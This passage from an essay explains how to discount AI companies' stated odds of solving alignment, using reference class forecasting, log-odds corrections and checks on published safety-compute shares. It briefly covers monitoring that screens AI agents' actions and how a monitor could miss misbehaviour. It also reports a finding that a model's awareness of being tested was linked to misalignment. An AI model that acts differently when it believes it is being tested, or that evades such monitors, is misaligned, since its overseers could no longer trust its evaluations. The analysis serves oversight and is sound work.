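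More than one explanation can be true at once. Even if a company's leaders care about safety and its safety researchers mostly need time to think, the company might still give those researchers less compute than they could use because a rival is about to release a better model.

### Why a high share may not be good news

Safety spending, like a voluntary pause, may be a sign that an organization is worried. Organizations that spend more on safety can therefore have lower odds of success even if the spending helps, just as people who take a lot of medicine are sicker on average than people who take none, even when the medicine works.

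Imagine 1,000 companies, half with an easy alignment problem and half with a hard one. They can partly tell which they have, so 20% of those with an easy problem and 60% of those with a hard one spend heavily on safety. Of the companies with an easy problem, 90% succeed whatever they spend. Heavy spending raises the success rate on a hard problem from 20% to 40%.

| | Successes with an easy problem | Successes with a hard problem | Overall success rate |
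|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spenders | 90 of 100 | 120 of 300 | 52.5% |
| Light spenders | 360 of 400 | 40 of 200 | 67% |

In this example, heavy spenders succeed less often than light spenders, even though spending never hurts and often helps. A reader who knew only that a company spent heavily should therefore be less hopeful about it than about a light spender.

AI companies all face much the same alignment problem, so if one devotes 20% of its compute to safety and a similar rival devotes 5%, the first probably has better odds. Within a single company, though, the safety share can rise while the estimate of its odds falls. A company that doubles its safety share after alarming test results has improved its chances compared with doing nothing, but its odds may still be worse than they seemed before the tests.

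### What companies count as safety

Companies can also raise their safety share without changing anyone's work, by counting more of it as safety. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 1,000 units to study how to align future systems, and another 100 to make its chatbot better at refusing harmful requests and following instructions. If it starts counting the chatbot work as safety too, its share rises from 6% to 16%.

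This isn't necessarily dishonest. Training on human feedback was a leading alignment method in 2023 and also made chatbots much better products. But a reader who wants to know a company's odds of aligning superintelligence should ask how much of the 16% would still be useful for systems that people can't understand.

OpenAI's emphasis moved toward existing models after the superalignment team closed. Kahn reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied much more on testing models in development than on theoretical work to make later, more powerful ones safe. According to Tech Brew, Altman said in the New Yorker article that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." A company could spend a large safety budget on such projects and do little alignment research.

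Monitoring is hard to classify as safety work. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses a lot of compute and can prevent harm, but it mainly catches misbehavior and doesn't remove the cause. If one company counts monitoring as safety work and another doesn't, the shares of resources they devote to safety aren't comparable.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a common definition of capability research for laws or voluntary agreements that limit it. They want the definition to work even if companies redescribe projects to get around it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. Anthropic was similarly strict about work that serves safety and capabilities equally. But a strict rule hides some useful safety work. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities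 that need little computing as negligible, which makes sense for limiting compute but overlooks safety research that depends mostly on people.

### Questions to ask about a published share

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures have little in common, although both are percentages of compute for safety.

| Question | OpenAI's 20% | Anthropic's 6% |
|---|---|---|
| What is it a share of? | The compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | The compute Anthropic used for AI R&D |
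| What period does it cover? | Four years, with no schedule | One week in July 2026 |
| What work counts? | Aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI later broadened to AI safety | Safety work, but not work that served capability equally |
| Did the company plan to use it, or actually use it? | Planned to | Used it |
| Can outsiders work out the amount? | No | Only roughly, from the prospectus |
| Can outsiders check it? | No | Not yet, but Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor it |

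The last question may be the hardest to answer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, including the hours and type of chip used, the kind of work, and the model and data involved. The companies would then publish totals for each kind of work, adjusted for chip speed.

Dean and Larsen argue that basic logs wouldn't be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error would be tolerable when measuring capability research, which takes 66% of compute in one of their examples, but it would be as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

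## Turning the evidence into a discounted estimate

The checks so far produce different kinds of findings, such as a promise that a company rewrote or a remark that hurt the speaker, and a reader still has to turn them into a probability. The reader can start with how often comparable efforts succeed, then ask how far the organization's statement should move that figure. This is better than taking the organization's own figure and lowering it.

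### Starting from how similar projects turned out

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped a team of academics and teachers write a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

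In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells this story to contrast two ways of forecasting. People who take the inside view reason from their own plan, staff and obstacles, while those who take the outside view ignore these details and look at how similar projects ended. Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a set of past projects large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

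Flyvbjerg applied this to transport. Costs had exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He used data from 172 completed road projects to calculate how much planners should add to a new road's budget. They should add 15% if they accept a 50% chance of overspending, and 32% if they accept only a 20% chance. For rail, the additions are 40% and 57%.

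*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes a test of the method on 18 projects. The analysts left out one project at a time, calculated the correction from the other 17, and compared the corrected estimate with the omitted project's actual cost. When the correction was meant to leave a 50% chance of an overrun, half the projects overran the corrected estimate, as they should have. But all 18 were road schemes in one city, which made them unusually easy to compare.

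The British government requires officials to make corrections like these. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to judging spending proposals, tells them to raise their estimates of costs and timescales and lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the correction on their own organization's past errors if they have the data. Otherwise they can use the generic figures in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which go up to 24% of the cost for a standard building and 200% for equipment and development, a category that includes software and "leading edge projects." These upper figures are averages of past overruns, so some projects overran by more.

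Officials must start with the upper figure and reduce it only when they have clear, independently verified evidence that they have dealt with the causes of overruns. In a worked example in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), officials first add £66 million to the cost of a £100 million project. They then spend £10 million to remove a £30 million risk, which reduces the addition to £36 million. A reader can likewise start with a full discount on an AI company's claims and reduce it as the company supplies evidence.

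The Treasury's upper figure for delays in equipment and development projects is 54%. Extending OpenAI's four-year goal by that much would move the deadline from July 2027 to about September 2029. This is only an illustration, because the Treasury's figure comes from ordinary public projects, and a research program may never finish.

Clinical trials are closer to alignment research, because a trial can fail even if everyone does the work well. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of newly registered trials how likely their own trials were to succeed in three respects (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 2022). Of the 4,443 leaders they asked, 740 replied.

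| What the leaders forecast | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statistically significant result in the treatment's favor | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Recruiting as many patients as planned | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Finishing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

On results, the leaders scored no better than if they had always answered 50%, and on recruitment and timing they did much worse. Many were also too confident. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the treatment works as well as they hope. Benjamin and colleagues point out that forecasts above 80% should therefore be rare, yet 22% of leaders gave at least 90%. Similarly, a plan for alignment can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely essential step.

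Only one leader in six replied, and nobody paid them for accuracy. Some may also have given hopeful forecasts to project confidence despite private doubts. The gap between forecasts and outcomes may therefore reflect both honest over-optimism and deliberate exaggeration, and the same may be true of companies' statements about alignment.

### Why no reference class fits alignment

Flyvbjerg accepts that reference classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that an outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent. Alignment has both problems because nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligence, so a reader has to use a success rate from something else.

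| Possible reference class | Success rate | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum teams that Kahneman's colleague remembered | About 60% finished | The teams could take as long as they needed |
| Clinical trials that aim for a significant result | 43% | Researchers know how to test for success and can try again |
| Clinical trials that aim to finish on time | 13% | A late trial is still useful |
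| MIRI's research program of 2017–2020 | 0 of 1 | It is a single case, and its methods differed from those companies use now |

These rates run from zero to 60%, so a reader could justify almost any prior by choosing the right reference class. The on-time rate may be more relevant than it looks, because an alignment method that arrives after superintelligence could be useless. But developers can give themselves more time by slowing down. Transformer quotes Greenblatt's view that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try," so a prior also depends on a guess about future effort.

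Readers should therefore consider several reference classes and say why they chose their prior. The evidence is more consistent about the direction of the error. Insiders were too hopeful on average about curriculum writing, transport and clinical trials, so it would be surprising if alignment researchers were an exception.

### A correction in two steps

Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts mainly to optimism bias, which is honest self-deception, and strategic misrepresentation, in which people deliberately present a project too favorably to win approval or money. When someone states odds, optimism bias can make their belief wrong, and strategic misrepresentation can make the stated figure differ from what they believe, so each needs its own correction.

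Whether to correct more for honest bias or for misrepresentation may depend on the size of the project. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that honest bias is the main problem in small projects that senior managers ignore, and that misrepresentation is the main problem in big, strategically important ones. Alignment at a leading AI company is more like the second kind, which is a reason to discount the company's estimates substantially for misrepresentation. A small research group's estimates may need a smaller discount.

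The corrections are easier to make in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it, and negative below it. Subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds divides the odds by a fixed number, so it works like the likelihood ratio and can never produce a probability below 0%. Subtracting 0.5, for example, divides the odds by about 1.65, which lowers 50% to 38% but 99% only to 98%.

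Suppose an organization says it has an 80% chance of solving alignment, which is 1.386 in log-odds. The reader thinks the organization overstates its chances in public, so they subtract 0.5 to get 0.886, or about 71%. This is the reader's estimate of what the organization privately believes.

The next step allows for the possibility that this belief is wrong. The reader's own prior is 20%, or −1.386. If the reader trusts the organization's judgment and the prior equally, the estimate is the average of the two:

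(0.5 × 0.886) + (0.5 × −1.386) = −0.25

This is a probability of about 44%. The result depends heavily on the weights:

| Weight on the organization's belief | Weight on the prior | Reader's estimate | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 31% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 3.1 |
| 75% | 25% | 58% | 5.5 |

The last column is a useful check. A reader who moves from 20% to 44% assumes the statement is about three times as likely to come from a program that will succeed as from one that will fail. That ratio is generous, given how often honest people are hopeful about programs that fail. If the reader thinks 1.6 is more realistic, they should give the organization's belief a weight of only about 20%.

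Going from a stated 80% to an estimate of 44% is a total correction of about 1.6 in log-odds. In the clinical trials, the gap between the trial leaders' average forecast and what happened was about 0.7 for results, 1.6 for recruitment and 2.8 for timing. So the correction is within the range for one group of experts, though it may still be wrong for another.

### How the earlier checks change the inputs

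The 0.5, the 20% and the weights are judgments. The earlier checks give reasons to raise or lower each one, but they can't determine its exact value. The table changes one input at a time, starting from the estimate of 44%.

| Check | Invented finding | Change to the inputs | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The organization said "likely," not 80% | The stated figure becomes 50–80% | 28–44% |
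| Cost | It took a large loss that an insincere organization would have avoided | Shading falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 48% |
| Interest | It made the statement while raising money | Shading rises from 0.5 to 1 | 38% |
| Past record | Its earlier forecasts were usually too hopeful | The weight on its belief falls to 25% | 31% |
| Resources | Its alignment team never got the computing power it was promised | The prior falls from 20% to 15% | 40% |

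An organization's record of past predictions should influence the weight most. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) includes this record in its version of reference class forecasting, and notes that in the best case a forecaster can compare a decision maker's past predictions with the outcomes. Hardly any such comparisons exist yet for alignment, which is a reason to keep the weight low.

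Reasonable readers could disagree about several inputs at once. One reader might choose a shading of 1, a weight of 25% and a prior of 15% and arrive at 23%, while another might choose 0.2, 75% and 30% and arrive at 66%. If neither can show that the other's inputs are unreasonable, the estimate should be a wide range. The calculation is still useful because it shows which inputs they disagree about.

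### Counting evidence only once

Several people often say similar things about the same program. Suppose a reader gives the program a 30% chance of success and hears three hopeful statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the statements are independent, the odds double three times, from 0.43 to 3.43, and the estimate rises to 77%. But if three colleagues are repeating the same test results, the second and third statements add almost nothing, so the combined ratio is close to 2 and the estimate should rise only to about 46%.

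Most real cases fall in between. Each colleague may have noticed something the others missed, so the second statement might have a ratio of 1.2 and the third 1.1, which would give an estimate of 53%. To choose these figures, the reader can ask how likely the second person was to agree once the first had spoken, even if the program was going to fail.

Statements from Anthropic's staff aren't independent of one another. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger thanks Leike, Marks, Olah and Jared Kaplan, so agreement among these colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Disagreement between Leike and Hubinger may be more informative, because it suggests that even the evidence available inside the company doesn't settle the question.

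A warning from another company is more independent. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in September and said it was getting harder to determine how capable advanced models are. Pachocki works with different models from Hubinger's, but researchers at the two companies read the same papers and sometimes change employers, so the warnings aren't fully independent.

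Readers can also count the same motive twice. If the organization in the example is raising money, a reader might increase the shading from 0.5 to 1, which lowers the estimate from 44% to 38%. Cutting the weight on its belief to 25% for the same reason would lower the estimate further, to 28%. Wanting to raise money gives an organization a reason to exaggerate, which justifies the first change, but the second is justified only if that motive also distorts what the organization privately believes.

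The prior can hide the same mistake. Someone who has followed a company for years may have a prior of 20% partly because of its earlier hopeful posts. A new post that repeats them should hardly change that 20%.

### Alternatives to correcting the statement

A reader could ask outside forecasters instead. Outsiders don't have to recruit for the program or sell its products, but they usually know less about it and may share the insiders' errors. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study in which cancer experts predicted trial results poorly. In another study, neurologists involved in a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts were, so asking the independent experts instead would not have removed a bias.

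Outside forecasts about alignment can also rest on very few people's judgments. *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, a play-money prediction market with apparently few traders, took its options from the three scenarios in Anthropic's 2023 essay. It gave a 56% chance that Anthropic would choose the intermediate scenario by 2030, an 11% chance that it would choose the optimistic one, a 4% chance that it would choose the pessimistic one, and a 29% chance that it would make no such statement. These are forecasts of what Anthropic will say, so they can't correct for any bias in what it says. Traders may have put the pessimistic scenario at 4% because they think a company would be reluctant to announce it.

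A good outside forecast is most useful as the prior in the two-step correction. If several careful forecasters with no stake in the program put its chances at 30%, a reader with no better information could use 30% as the prior instead of 20%.

Another option is to give only a range. A range is more honest than a figure such as 43.8%, which would suggest precision that nobody has. But a range of 20% to 70% may not help someone who has to decide. The Treasury faced a similar problem when it found too little data to correct officials' forecasts of benefits. It told officials to calculate switching values, the values at which a decision would change.

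Suppose a donor would fund the invented organization only if its chance of success were above 40%. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimate crosses 40% when the weight on the organization's belief reaches about 43%. The donor then only needs to decide whether the organization's judgment deserves more weight than that. If the donor would make the same choice anywhere in the range, more work on the estimate would be wasted.

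The remaining alternative is to judge the organization's published argument directly. This is often the best choice when the argument is clear and the reader has the expertise to follow it, because a good argument doesn't depend on trust in its author.

### What a motive can and cannot show

Judging an argument false because of who made it is a form of the genetic fallacy. Leike works for a company that benefits from optimism, but that doesn't make his argument for automated alignment research wrong, nor does MIRI's need for donations invalidate its argument that extinction is likely.

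A motive weakens testimony, which readers have to take on the speaker's word, but not an argument they can check themselves. Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* contains both. He reports that when his team removed a set of training data from Opus 4.5, the model became less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Outsiders who can't repeat the experiment should discount this report because Anthropic has an interest in the result. He also argues that a human-level automated researcher could solve whatever alignment problems humans could, and anyone can look for a flaw in that argument.

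One reader of the post did so without mentioning Leike's employer. The reader worried that similar models would make the same mistakes, and made two other points about research that calls for judgment. First, a whole project involves judgment, including how a model organizes its code and which patterns it reports, so people can't isolate the risky part and check only that. Second, as models go beyond what humans can do, their training will include fewer human examples of good judgment in the same kind of work.

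Leike could answer that people already supervise junior researchers even though they can't check every decision, and that a model doesn't have to be perfect to be more reliable than a junior researcher. The strength of that answer depends on how often models make subtle errors and how many of those errors reviewers miss. Knowing who pays Leike wouldn't help anyone measure either rate.

An organization's motives still matter when readers judge its arguments, because it chooses which arguments to publish. One that wants to seem hopeful may publish five good reasons for optimism and leave out six good reasons for doubt. Each published argument could be sound and the overall impression still wrong. Readers can correct for this by also reading the best critics. Those who lack the expertise to judge between the organization and its critics have to decide whom to trust, using all the earlier checks.

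### Anthropic's statements in 2026

Statements by Anthropic's staff in 2026 seem to conflict. Leike thought alignment increasingly looked solvable, while Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track. Mowshowitz also thought the company's prospectus played down how willing it was to make real sacrifices for safety.

Leike and Hubinger disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both say the problem is unsolved, and a problem can be solvable before anyone has a plan to solve it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 blog post, suggests how both could be right. It argues models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

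To apply the correction, a reader first has to define the event. Suppose the event is that Anthropic's methods will align the first superintelligence it builds. Neither Leike nor Hubinger gave a probability for this in 2026 (Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for human extinction), so the reader has to supply one for each of them.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What Leike's post implies | 70% | A guess, because "solvable" could mean almost anything above 50% |
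| Shading by Leike | 0.3 | A guess, kept low because the post admits failures |
| What Hubinger's remark implies | 35% | A guess, because "not clearly on track" could mean 10% or 50% |
| Shading by Hubinger | 0 | A judgment, because the remark ran against his interest |
| Weight on their combined belief | 25% | A judgment, because neither has a scored record on alignment |
| Prior | 20% | A guess, because no reference class fits |

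Correcting for shading lowers Leike's figure to 63%. Because the two men share so much evidence, it makes more sense to average their beliefs than to treat them as independent evidence. The average is about 49%, and combining it with the prior gives an estimate of about 26%.

The apparent conflict has little effect on the estimate. If Leike meant 90% rather than 70%, the estimate rises only to 29%. If the reader uses only Hubinger's remark, perhaps because it came after the security incidents in July, the estimate falls to 23%. Changing the prior has a much larger effect. A prior of 10% gives an estimate of 16%, and a prior of 40% gives 42%.

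Other evidence can adjust these guesses but not replace them. The access that Anthropic gave METR's evaluators supports a low figure for shading. The 6% of research computing power that went to safety might justify a lower prior, but outsiders can't say how much lower. The prospectus's warning that alignment may become harder to measure is a reason to put less weight on Leike's test results, but it shouldn't also count as a third opinion.

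So 26% is mainly the reader's own prior, moved a little by what Anthropic's staff said. Quoting it as an estimate based on those statements would overstate how much they influenced it.

### The cost of believing nothing

The reasons to doubt AI companies don't justify ignoring everything they say. The trial leaders' forecasts were much too high, but a reader who corrected them for optimism would still have learned something. In a pair of trials where one succeeded and one failed, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

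Ignoring only the good news is also inconsistent. In the earlier example of a biased program director, a reader started at 50%, and praise should have raised the estimate to 58% while criticism should have lowered it to 14%. If the reader accepts criticism but stays at 50% after praise, the estimate will average about 44% after the conversation, because the director gives praise 82.5% of the time. A reader who expects that drop before the conversation should either lower the estimate already or give praise some credit.

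If alignment starts to go well, companies will probably be the first to report it. A reader who gives their reports no weight would keep the same estimate however much progress the companies made. The reader can avoid this by deciding in advance which good news would change the estimate and by how much.

Anthropic published a figure in September that could serve as a test. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company screens every action its research agents take before they carry it out. In August it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. The low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the screening misses most of what they do wrong, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If outside evaluators secretly planted harmful actions and the screening caught nearly all of them, the same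 low rate would be much stronger evidence that the agents behave well, and a reader who had said so beforehand would have to raise their estimate.

Critics' estimates also need correcting for exaggeration. Suppose a campaign group gives the invented organization a 5% chance, and the reader thinks the group exaggerates the danger as much as the organization exaggerates its prospects. Adding 0.5 to the group's log-odds raises its 5% to about 8%. If the reader then averages the log-odds of the group's corrected figure, the organization's corrected figure of 71% and the prior of 20%, the estimate is about 27%. Correcting only the organization's figure would have given about 24%.

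The checks also apply to critics such as CA23, who wrote *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) under a pseudonym. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then spend its lead over competitors on alignment research. CA23 calls this strategy deeply flawed, partly because the lead will probably be less than a month. Readers can't look up CA23's employer, grievances or past forecasts, so CA23's word alone deserves little weight. But the prediction about the lead is specific enough to check, and readers can judge the arguments without knowing who made them. CA23 also concedes that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. That concession deserves more weight from a critic than it would in an Anthropic press release.
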